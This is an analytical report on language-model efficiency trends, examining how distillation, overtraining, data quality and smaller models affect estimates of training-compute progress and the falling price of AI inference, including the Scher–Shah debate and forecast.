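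Small models' scores have risen partly because the models are trained on more tokens. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens instead of 160 billion takes 94 times the compute. By the refitted formula, a compute-optimal run would achieve the same improvement with 17 times the compute. On a chart of scores against model size, the improvement looks like rapid progress, even though the methods haven't improved.

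Better data probably explains more of the gain in efficiency than better model recipes do. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of published recipes and public text collections, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per run and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text had the same effect as using 12 times the compute, compared with 3.7 times for replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one.

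The MIT team could not have found this gain, because it ran no experiments on datasets. It judged models by their loss, which is hard to compare between models trained on different text. Epoch AI suggests that most measured software progress may come from better data.

Patel and Han think a small model gains more from careful selection because it has little room for useless text. A large model can absorb more of it and may do better with a bigger, less filtered collection. They trained only small models, so this remains a conjecture. Their result also depends on the benchmarks, which are mostly multiple-choice questions in English. The Pile, a collection that includes code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than the much simpler 2019 collection.

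Changing both the text and the recipe improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 2.5 times over two years. The earlier comparison of Llama 3 8B with Chinchilla, released two years before it, implied a gain of about 4.5 times. Patel and Han used the same tokenizer throughout, so their figure leaves out gains from better tokenizers, for which the MIT paper cites an estimate of 1.68 times. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.68 gives 4.2. The close match is partly luck, since the scales and tests differ, but known improvements can plausibly account for the gain without a teacher model.

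Distillation gives a small model the results of training already done on another model, its teacher. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) compared distillation with ordinary fine-tuning for Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The advantage of distillation was largest with little data, reaching up to 5 percentage points with 10,000 examples, and shrank as the training set grew. Even with plenty of data, gains were still substantial when the teacher had already been trained on a wider range of tasks. The MIT experiments didn't test distillation, so the slow progress they found at small scale is compatible with fast progress in distilled models.

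### Why larger students can gain more in experiments

Busbridge and colleagues concluded that larger models are more likely to benefit from distillation, because supervised pretraining needs a larger budget to catch up with distillation when the student is larger. This seems to conflict with the pattern in released models, where the gains are largest in small models. But their comparison assumes that a developer can choose the ideal teacher for each student, and that teacher may not exist for a student near the frontier.

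With a fixed teacher, the order reverses and smaller students gain more. Suppose the teacher has a loss of 2.00 and each student trains on 20 tokens per parameter. Under the law's published constants, the teacher lowers the loss of a 1-billion-parameter student by 0.10 and of a 3-billion-parameter student by 0.05. A 10-billion-parameter student would reach a loss of 1.97 without a teacher. Learning only from this teacher would make it worse, because under the law a student's loss is never lower than its teacher's.

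*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports an effect in the same direction. The larger the student was relative to its teacher, the less data ordinary training needed to overtake distillation. Ordinary training also did better once the student had more data than its teacher.

The smallest students may not gain the most from a teacher either. Busbridge's law implies that a teacher stops lowering the loss at roughly 3,000 tokens per parameter, and with 36 trillion tokens, every model below about 12 billion parameters is past that threshold. If the law holds so far beyond the experiments, extra text should lower the smallest models' loss more than a teacher would. Teachers should help most with students that are well below the frontier but too large to get that many tokens per parameter.

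### What small models don't gain

Small models have caught up much more in reasoning than in factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on about 1,300 factual questions. Some were easy, while others asked for the founding year of an obscure museum or the research field of a little-cited computer scientist.

A model can't work out such answers from general knowledge, so it has to store them. Picking one year out of 500 takes about nine bits of information, and earlier research suggests that language models store roughly two to four bits per parameter. A better training method may use more of that capacity, but it can't reduce the number of bits needed to store the year. Reasoning is different because one procedure applies to many problems, so better training can fit more reasoning ability into the same parameters.

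Among 93 models with known sizes, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Newer models scored hardly any higher than older ones of the same size. If their factual recall had improved as fast as the "densing law" implies, an estimate that capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months, scores would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. The table shows how fast scores rose on several tests after Li adjusted for model size.

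| Test | What it mainly tests | Models | Points gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Factual recall | 10 | 0.03 |
| Li's questions | Rare facts | 93 | 0.09 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 30 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 25 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 30 | 1.99 |

On GPQA Diamond, models of the same size gained about 24 points a year. Developers reported their own scores on the four standard tests, and contamination may have raised some of these. Still, the contrast is too large to dismiss, and it matches the Gemma results, where a new 4-billion-parameter model beat an older 27-billion-parameter one at math but recalled fewer facts.

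Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't close the gap. It raised scores on Li's questions by an average of only 2.3 points across 30 models and made no difference on the most obscure facts.

Li's paper had serious flaws when it first appeared. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a replication on the forum LessWrong, found that 131 of the original 1,400 questions were ambiguous or wrong and that a scoring rule in the code contradicted the paper. Correcting these cut the estimated sizes of the top proprietary models from around 10 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism and later revised the paper. But every check, including comparisons within the same company and the same model family, still showed no improvement at a fixed size.

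The flat trend doesn't prove that small models have reached their capacity for storing facts. More text helps a model learn a rare fact only if the text contains that fact, and developers may filter out pages with obscure facts or see little value in teaching them.

Controlled training runs also suggest that recalling facts takes more parameters than writing code. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets. At the same budget, larger models trained on less text did better on knowledge questions, while smaller models trained on more text did better on code.

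They then checked whether this was only due to the mix of code and factual text in the training data. At their smallest budget, they varied the share of factual text from 22 to 85 percent and the share of code from 11 to more than 80 percent. Larger models were still better for knowledge when the share of factual text matched the share of code in the comparison. Changing the mix had a noisier effect on knowledge than on code, and they used code as a stand-in for reasoning. Even so, the result suggests that overtraining a small model is more worthwhile for a coding assistant than for a model that must answer factual questions from memory.

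### Model-written data at the frontier

The largest models are also trained on other models' output, so the advantage of small ones is a matter of degree. Patel and Han write that synthetic data is obviously widely used at the leading labs, although they did not test how well it works. Alibaba trained its largest and smallest Qwen3 models on the same model-written text.

A frontier model can also learn from a teacher that is neither larger nor better overall, as long as the teacher is better at something. R1, one of DeepSeek-V3's teachers, was no larger than V3 and shared its base model, but reinforcement learning had given it reasoning skills that V3 lacked.

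Shared mistakes are some evidence that models learn from other companies' models. Li measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to rare-fact questions that both missed. Models from different companies matched only 2 percent of the time on average. But Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 matched several other companies' models 36 to 50 percent of the time, which Li considers consistent with heavy training on their outputs. OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4 matched on 8 of 21 questions. A high match rate is weak evidence about any one pair, because Li compared about 14,000 pairs and two models can pick up the same error from the web.

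Some frontier models may be heavily overtrained too. Patel and Han estimate that they are trained at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio, or about 2,000 tokens per parameter, because developers want to save compute during reinforcement learning and when the models are used. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need 200 trillion tokens to reach that ratio, more than five times Qwen3's training set. Such ratios are therefore easiest to reach in models that activate only a small part of their network for each token.

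The frontier may also depend less on pretraining compute now than it did in the data from Mertens and colleagues, which end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models. When they added ten reasoning models, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. Patel and Han attribute much of the progress of the past two years to reinforcement learning. Once reinforcement learning has produced a stronger model, its developer can use that model's answers to train the next generation of models at every size.

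## How do distilled and overtrained models change estimates of training efficiency?

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score. Distillation makes it look faster when estimates leave out the teacher's compute, while the spread of overtraining makes it look slower. Published estimates range from about 3 times a year to about 60 times, though differences in method probably explain more of that range than distilled models do.

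### Fitting a line to the cheapest models

To build such a trend, a researcher picks a score, lists every model that has reached it in order of release, and keeps only those that took less training compute than every earlier model on the list. The researcher then plots the logarithm of their training compute against release date and fits a straight line. If the line drops by s powers of ten a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of 10^s each year, so s = 1.2 means a 16-fold annual fall.

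Suppose the first model to score 60 came out in January 2023 and took 900 units of compute, and a second reached that score with 300 units in January 2024. Methods keep improving threefold a year, so by January 2025 a compute-optimal model could reach it with 100 units. The table shows the trend for four kinds of model that developers might release that month instead. For models with a teacher, training and running the teacher took 500 units.

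| Model released in January 2025 | Its own training | With its teacher | Yearly fall, own training only | Yearly fall, teacher counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal, no teacher | 100 | 100 | 3.0 times | 3.0 times |
| Distilled | 25 | 525 | 6.0 times | 1.7 times |
| Overtrained | 225 | 225 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| Distilled and overtrained | 56 | 556 | 4.0 times | 1.7 times |

With three evenly spaced points, the fitted slope depends only on the first and last. The fall from 900 to 25 is 36-fold over two years, or sixfold a year. When the teacher's compute is included, the distilled model sets no record and the lowest figure stays at 300, an average fall of 1.7 times a year. A line fitted only to the record-setting models would leave out the year without a record and still give a threefold fall a year.

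The two distortions partly cancel in the bottom row, but only by chance. At each date, the method selects the model that reached a given score with the least training compute, so it drops an overtrained model whenever a compute-optimal one has reached the same score. It favors a distilled student whose teacher isn't counted, because the student's compute looks low. Minitron 4B is a real example, since its compute looks 50 times lower than Flan-UL2's until one adds the teacher's.

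Distillation, like overtraining, bends the trend only while the practice is spreading, because a constant saving would shift every point down equally.

Counting operations also leaves out some engineering. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, points out that as chips get faster, companies have to work hard just to keep them equally busy. An outsider comparing operations from one year to the next would record that work as growth in compute, not as algorithmic progress.

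### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) covered models from 2012 to 2023 and measured ability by loss. It found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved roughly every eight months, or fell about threefold a year. Its formula treats parameters and training text separately, so overtraining need not distort the estimate. But the estimate covers only pretraining, so it misses gains from later tuning, including distillation at that stage.

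In their 2025 study, Ho and colleagues, a largely different team, used benchmark scores instead. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to give each model a single capability number, C. They then related it to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Estimating k required models that differed in compute but shared the same methods and data. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

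The estimate is very uncertain. Using the value of k from one family at a time gives rates of 5, 4 and 20 times a year, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. Estimating k from all models with known compute, rather than from families, lowers the rate to 2.7, probably because newer models have both more compute and better methods, which makes compute look more effective than it is. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* nonetheless reports the sixfold figure without a range.

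Ho's team also fitted trends directly for ten overlapping bands of capability, much as in the invented example. The estimated efficiency gains ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. The team put this analysis in an appendix as a check because each band contained so few models.

The highest estimate comes from a direct fit of the same kind. In the MIRI post, Aaron Scher used compute figures from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, then an average of ten benchmarks. He covered models from 2023 to 2025 and included distilled ones, since later developers will normally have earlier models to learn from. He fitted a separate line for each score from 5 to 60 in steps of five.

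| Study | Models | Distilled models | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023, pretraining only | Not treated separately | 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main estimate | Most capable of their time | Dropped where known | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| The same, with distilled models | Most capable of their time | Kept | 5 times |
| The same, direct fits | Ten bands of capability | Apparently dropped | Median 10 times (2 to 400) |
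| Scher (2025), median of the lines | 2023–2025 | Kept | 16 times |
| Scher (2025), weighted average | 2023–2025 | Kept | 57 times |

The weights in the last row are Scher's judgments of how reliable each line is. His overall estimate was about 20 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200, which is more cautious than the title of his post.

### Putting the distilled models back

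Adding distilled models to the 2025 study lowered its estimate of training efficiency growth from 6× to 5× per year. In the invented example, adding them raised the estimate, but the drop in the study is tiny compared with the uncertainty.

This is a weak test, though, because the main estimate follows the most capable models, and distilled models are mostly cheaper, less capable versions of those. Adding them also added a fourth family for estimating k, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, so two things changed at once.

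A second version of the analysis follows the models with the highest b at each date, meaning those that did best for their compute. Distilled students should matter more here. Adding them raised the yearly rate from 8 to 9 with the value of k from the first Llama family, but left it at 4 with the value from Llama 2 and at 30 with the value from Llama 3.1. However, the data include few small models. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that it prioritizes testing frontier models and covers smaller ones less evenly.

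It is also unclear which models belong in the distilled group. Ho and colleagues list the models in their code repository but give no rule for choosing them, and they concede that public information often doesn't show whether a model was distilled. They think OpenAI's o3 may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5. Many recent models probably trained on synthetic text too, but outsiders don't know how much, and there is no obvious amount above which a model should count as distilled. The supposedly undistilled group therefore probably contains some distilled models, and the comparison measures only the effect of the listed ones.

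Hidden distillation may also have affected the value of k. The team was suspicious of the Llama 3.1 family, which gave a k of only 0.12 and hence the rate of 20 times a year, but kept it because, as far as they knew, Meta had not distilled the smaller models. However, Meta did use the 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller ones during tuning. That would narrow the gap in ability between them, make extra compute look less useful, and so raise the estimate of progress in methods. Overtraining the smaller models would have the opposite effect, because it raises their compute more than their ability. This explanation is only a possibility, but if it is right, dropping distilled models from the trend doesn't keep distillation out of the estimate.

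### Outliers and short windows

Scher's method is sensitive to individual models. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and a co-author of the 2025 study, objected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, drove the result. Both are widely believed to have used a lot of compute for their capabilities. When a trend line starts with an inefficient model, the later models appear to show rapid progress.

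Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44× per year, and the median stayed at 16× per year. Shah withdrew the claim, but still thought this was a large drop in the average from removing two models, and preferred the median.

The line for a score of 45 is a bigger problem for the average because it implies a 30,000-fold fall in compute per year. Grok 3 reached that score in February 2025, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute. Scher acknowledges that this gap doesn't reflect a tenfold improvement invented that week. Without Grok 3, the slope is still about 3.5 powers of ten per year. Leaving out the whole line lowers the weighted average from 57 to about 25, while the median stays at about 16.

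Annual rates extrapolated from short periods are especially unreliable. Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the compute. Compounded over twelve months, that rate would mean a more than 200-million-fold improvement in efficiency.

The line for a score of 10 shows a 70-fold fall per year, but it is based on only three record-setting models, the last released in April 2024. Removing one of them gives an estimate from 1.2-fold to 10-million-fold per year, depending on which is removed. No model in the data set a new record after April 2024, up to late September 2025, and spreading the same fall over the whole period would give only about 6-fold per year.

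The starting points also tend to be too high at the lower scores. GPT-4 is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20, because weaker models that could have passed the lowest of these earlier, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo with a score of 8.3, have no compute estimate. Starting those lines at GPT-4's much larger compute makes them too steep. Scher therefore gave the lines for 5, 10 and 15 less weight, and the results barely depend on them.

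For these reasons the median is the better summary. The median of 16 times a year is not far from the 10 that Ho's team got from the same kind of fit, apparently without distilled models. Whether one uses a direct fit or a formula affects the estimate more here than whether one keeps the distilled models, at least those that can be identified.

### Test scores and reasoning

Shah raised two further concerns about rising scores: developers increasingly tune their models to popular benchmarks, and more test questions leak into training text over time. Scher accepted both as limitations.

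Ho and colleagues had tested for the first by comparing models' capability on benchmarks that leading developers report with their capability on benchmarks that those developers don't. Models did 0.12 units better on the reported ones, a difference that could be due to chance. With their average value of k, though, 0.12 units corresponds to about a factor of two in training compute. If even part of that gap arose in a single year, it would noticeably inflate that year's estimate.

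Some of the index's scores for older models were also estimates that Artificial Analysis had not yet replaced with its own test results. When Scher used only models from July 2024 onward, most of which had been tested, the median was 17 and the weighted average was 71.

Reasoning models are harder to account for. Scher used each model's score at its highest reasoning effort, so a recent model could make up for less training with longer answers. He compared reasoning training to the Transformer, which is counted as progress. Shah replied that training compute used to be a good stand-in for the total cost of getting a result, but is no longer one now that models can use much more compute on each answer. Scher considers the cost of running models small where catastrophic misuse is concerned, citing a study in which a working cyberattack cost about $24 of model use. Shah thinks current models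 are too far from that kind of danger for it to be the right test, and that running costs matter for ordinary useful work.

Estimates of progress depend heavily on the measure used. In data that Anthropic released in December 2026, three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A study based on loss, like the one from 2024, would find almost no progress among them. Conversely, the evaluator METR estimated that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, without a matching acceleration in capabilities.

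Training a model to reason also takes compute, which Scher's figures generally leave out along with other tuning after pretraining. He thinks the omitted compute is below 10 percent of pretraining compute for the vast majority of the models he covered. Epoch AI estimates a similar share for o1, relative to GPT-4o's pretraining, but found that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. As that share grows, counting only pretraining will understate the compute used for newer models and make training efficiency appear to improve faster than it does.

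### Two Qwen models

To check the trend, Scher compared two models that Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. Training Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, calculated with the 6ND rule plus 10% for later tuning. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts that activates only about 3 billion parameters per token, took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, 11 times less, and beat the older model when run in thinking mode. If training compute requirements fall 57-fold a year, the higher of the two estimates, an 11-fold drop should take 7.1 months, which is close to the actual gap between the releases.

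Reasoning is only part of the explanation, because the base versions of the two models, before later tuning, were very close in ability even though one had taken 11 times as much compute as the other. Reasoning also made the newer model more expensive to use. It wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one, which cost about $38 instead of $3.40 at the prices Scher considered most representative. The newer model still needed only roughly a third as many operations, because it uses so few parameters for each token.

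But the comparison leaves out the teachers' compute. The Qwen team taught Qwen3-30B-A3B to reason by distilling larger Qwen3 models into it. If the teacher was Qwen3-32B, training that teacher on 36 trillion tokens took about 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding all of the teacher's compute brings the student's total to 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and reduces the 11-fold saving to 1.1-fold. Dividing the teacher's compute equally among the six small Qwen3 models that were distilled this way leaves a saving of about 4.5-fold.

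The base version did not go through that stage, so its result is better evidence of training that takes less compute. But earlier Qwen models generated trillions of its training tokens, and nobody outside Alibaba knows how much compute that took.

### The forecast for September 2026

Scher also made a testable prediction. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on September 29, 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher predicted the least training compute any model would have used to reach a score of 65 by one year after that release, and Shah gave a rival forecast.

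| | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80 percent interval (FLOP) | Implied yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20 times (2 to 200) |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² to 1 × 10²⁴ | 13 times (4 to 63) |

Scher and Shah had argued at length about the method, but their forecasts are close. Shah agreed that threefold a year is too low for catch-up progress, and his interval excludes that rate, though Scher's includes it. Shah also expected the forecast to overstate progress in methods because of the problems with test scores and reasoning.

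The date has passed, but neither forecast can be scored cleanly. Artificial Analysis has changed the makeup of its index, as Scher expected, so a score of 65 no longer represents the same level of ability. To score the forecasts, someone would have to test newer models on the 2025 version of the index and know how much compute it took to train them. They can't know this for some of the most likely candidates. For example, Google has not published a token count for Gemma 4.

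Even a clear result would not show how much distillation contributed. Scher's central figure is roughly the compute needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens. A student model of that size could satisfy the forecast even if its teacher took more compute to train than DeepSeek's model.

### When outsiders guess the compute

All these trends depend on compute figures that developers often keep secret. When a developer publishes a model's size and training text, Epoch AI calculates the number of training operations from them. Otherwise, it may have to estimate compute from the number of chips and how long they ran, which requires more assumptions.

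The direct method selects the model trained with the least compute at each date, so underestimates of training compute distort its results most. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates as high as 200 times a year, until he found that the database entries for a couple of small models were wrong. Overestimates matter mainly for the first model on a trend line. If that model's compute is overestimated by a factor of three, the yearly rate comes out nine times too high when the line covers six months, but only 1.7 times too high when it covers two years.

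Public estimates of the compute used to train Anthropic's models have typically been too high, according to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, had put some Opus models at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and has since lowered that guess.

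Anthropic had also corrected an outsider earlier, in 2025, when it told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model. Willison (2025) reproduces the note. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is one of the models on Scher's problematic line for a score of 45.

Errors in compute estimates affect the formula used by Ho's team differently depending on which models they involve. Overestimating a model's compute threefold lowers its b by 0.18, which is about seven months of progress at the team's central rate. If outsiders overestimate the compute of old and new frontier models by the same factor, the trend doesn't change. If the overestimate has grown over time, methods have improved faster than the estimates suggest.

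Researchers can't simply apply the same correction to other companies. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals but has no access to their data.

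## How much of the fall in the price of AI comes from smaller models?

Most of the fall in the price per token probably comes from models that do the same job with fewer parameters. Distillation helps make this possible, as do overtraining, better training text and mixture-of-experts designs, but nobody has published the data needed to rank them.

Overtraining and distillation distort estimates of training efficiency in opposite directions, but both make a model cheaper to use. A model with N active parameters needs about 2N operations per token, regardless of how it was trained. The provider of a distilled model doesn't run the teacher model again for each answer, and the extra training text used in overtraining doesn't add to the cost of an answer.

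### How fast prices fall

In 2025, Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching a given score fell on six benchmarks. Its fitted trend line shows the price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond falling by a factor of 40 a year. The actual price fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024, which is a factor of 27 a year.

The price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the score. The fastest trend, for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, covers four models released over seven months, so its annual rate is an extrapolation.

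These are prices per token, and newer models often write many more tokens per answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplies each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used to complete a benchmark. It focuses on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on AIME-style math problems. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software bugs, the estimated factor was 4.7 a year, but there were so few models that the data are consistent with no fall.

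Newer estimates are similar or higher. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates very roughly that the price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It warns that Epoch's earlier per-token analysis is not ideal evidence, because that analysis leaves out reasoning models and is probably unusually vulnerable to benchmark contamination. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price falls by a factor of 13 a year.

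All these figures are for reaching a fixed score. But the cost of running the best model at the time has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, because the best models have become larger and reason at greater length.

Prices within one class of model fall much more slowly than the price of reaching a fixed score. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that the price of economy models halves every 1.10 years, a factor of 1.9 a year, and that of mid-tier models every 1.55 years, a factor of 1.6 a year. This suggests that a fixed score gets cheaper mainly because a model from a cheaper class reaches it, and less because the original model's price drops.

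### Splitting one price fall

The price of an answer is roughly a product of four things:

price = 2N × T × c × m

N is the number of active parameters and T is the number of tokens per answer. The provider's cost per operation, c, depends on the price of chips and on how well the serving software uses them. The last factor, m, is the ratio of price to cost, which reflects the provider's margin. Because the factors multiply, we can divide a fall in price among them by taking logarithms.

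In April 2024, Llama 3 70B cost $0.89 per million tokens and had an Arena rating of 1206, according to Epoch AI. That October, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B cost $0.07 and had a rating of 1211. The price per token for roughly the same rating had fallen by a factor of 12.7 in five and a half months.

| Cause | Factor | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer parameters (70 billion to 8 billion) | 8.75 | 85% |
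| Cheaper hardware | 1.13 | 5% |
| Margins and serving software | 1.29 | 10% |
| Tokens per answer | 1, by assumption | 0% |
| Total | 12.7 | 100% |

The hardware figure assumes that chips deliver 30 percent more performance per dollar each year. The figure for margins and software is the remainder. Together, the three account for a factor of 1.45, which is plausible for such a short period. The price of Llama 2 7B, an unchanged model, fell from $0.20 to $0.13 between December 2023 and April 2024, a factor of 1.5.

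Prices don't always follow size this closely. In Scher's comparison of two Qwen models, the newer one activated about one twenty-fourth as many parameters per token, but its test run cost more, at about $0.63 per million tokens written compared with about $0.40 for the older model. Sellers set prices by what buyers will pay as well as by cost.

The number of tokens a model uses can also matter more than its size. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 percent in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, according to Epoch AI, and the total cost was about a third as high. Token use fell by a factor of 8.6, so the price per token must have nearly tripled, and the whole saving came from shorter answers.

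### The densing law

The best-known estimate of how fast models shrink is the "densing law". *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. Effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well. If an 8-billion-parameter model matches a 24-billion-parameter reference model, its density is 3.

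To find effective sizes, Sun Maosong's team trained small reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted a formula for loss. They then used stronger models to relate loss to scores on five benchmarks. Among 29 open base models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. The published version covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

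Effective size assumes a reference model trained on only 1 trillion tokens, so a newer model trained on far more text gets a higher density even if its methods are no better. As a rough estimate from the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need about 23 billion parameters to reach the same predicted loss as Gemma 2 9B, which was trained on 8 trillion. The extra text alone would therefore give Gemma a density of 2.5, most of the 3 that Xiao and colleagues measured. The formula also implies that no reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens could match Llama 3.1 405B, whatever its size.

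This objection does not explain the whole trend. Llama 1 had a density below 0.1, even though Meta trained it on up to 1.4 trillion tokens, about as much as the reference model. That gap of more than tenfold must come from something else, such as better text, better methods or training text that resembles the tests. Xiao and colleagues credit both more and better data.

Their price data allow a second rough estimate of the share that comes from smaller models. The price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell from $20 per million tokens in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024, a factor of 267. If the model size needed for the same performance halved every 3.3 months, it would shrink by a factor of about 67 over those 20 months. That leaves a factor of about four for hardware, serving software and margins. On a logarithmic scale, size accounts for about three-quarters of the fall, a little less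 than in the comparison of Llama and Gemini.

The savings depend on the task. Li found that models of a given size have barely improved at recalling rare facts. A small model is therefore a poor substitute for a large one when the buyer needs such facts.

### Frontier performance at home

The memory of a consumer graphics card changes little in a year, so we can track how quickly models are shrinking, without using prices, by looking at the models that fit on one. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open models that run on a consumer card trail the frontier by a year or less on GPQA, MMLU, Arena ratings and the Artificial Analysis index.

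Part of this lag is the time open models of any size take to catch up with closed ones. The best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, according to Epoch AI, up from about three months in its October 2025 estimate. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months. Many of these open models are far too large for a home computer, so the figures don't update the consumer lag, but they suggest that shrinking a model to fit a home computer takes perhaps eight months beyond the time open models take to catch up.

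Benchmarks may make the lag look too short. Epoch AI notes that distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle overall.

### Removing competition and hardware

Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate technical progress across the whole market. They assumed that open models sell for close to the cost of running them, because any company can host one. If prices fell faster for all models than for open ones, the difference should then reflect shrinking margins. The table shows their yearly factors for models on the price-performance frontier.

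| | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Open models only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Implied effect of competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| What remains | 3.2 | 3.3 |

This is the source of the widely quoted figure of threefold a year, which may be slightly too low. Gundlach and colleagues treat hardware costs as falling by 30 percent a year, so they divide by 1.43. But the 30 percent in their source is a rise in performance per dollar, which means dividing by 1.3 and leaves a remainder of about 3.5.

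Other uncertainties are much larger. The 90 percent interval for GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5 to 6.8. The implied effect of competition differs by a factor of two between the two tests, so the data constrain it poorly. The result also depends on counting only frontier models. Among all open models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than expected from hardware improvements alone. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were pursuing other goals, such as speed.

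They also compare their figure with an experimental study that found energy efficiency improved by a factor of 3.1 between 2023 and 2025, after adjusting for hardware. That is a factor of only about 1.8 per year.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) still uses the threefold estimate in a model of whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty in the model's answer.

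### Is distillation the main cause?

Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that distillation is the main explanation for the threefold trend. As the largest models improve, the small models distilled from them also improve and then pass scores that used to require a bigger model.

A commenter objected that distillation helps only once. Small models jump ahead when developers first adopt it, but afterwards they improve only as fast as their teachers. Byrnes replied that improving at that rate is enough to keep prices falling. A better teacher makes a better student of any given size, so a developer can use a smaller student to match an earlier score. The commenter accepted this for students of a fixed size.

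The reply is sound but limited, because under the scaling law from Busbridge and colleagues, strengthening the teacher brings diminishing returns. Matching a teacher's probabilities in pretraining is therefore unlikely to cut the required model size threefold every year. Training on a teacher's written reasoning has more potential to do so, because teachers have improved so much at reasoning.

Distilled models are common among the cheapest ones. Of the 21 price trends in Epoch AI's 2025 data, nine end with phi-4, which Microsoft trained heavily on model-written text. Eleven end with one of Google's Gemini Flash models, and the same commenter describes the later models in that family as distilled. But phi-4 was also trained on about 700 tokens per parameter, so overtraining may explain its low price as much as distillation does.

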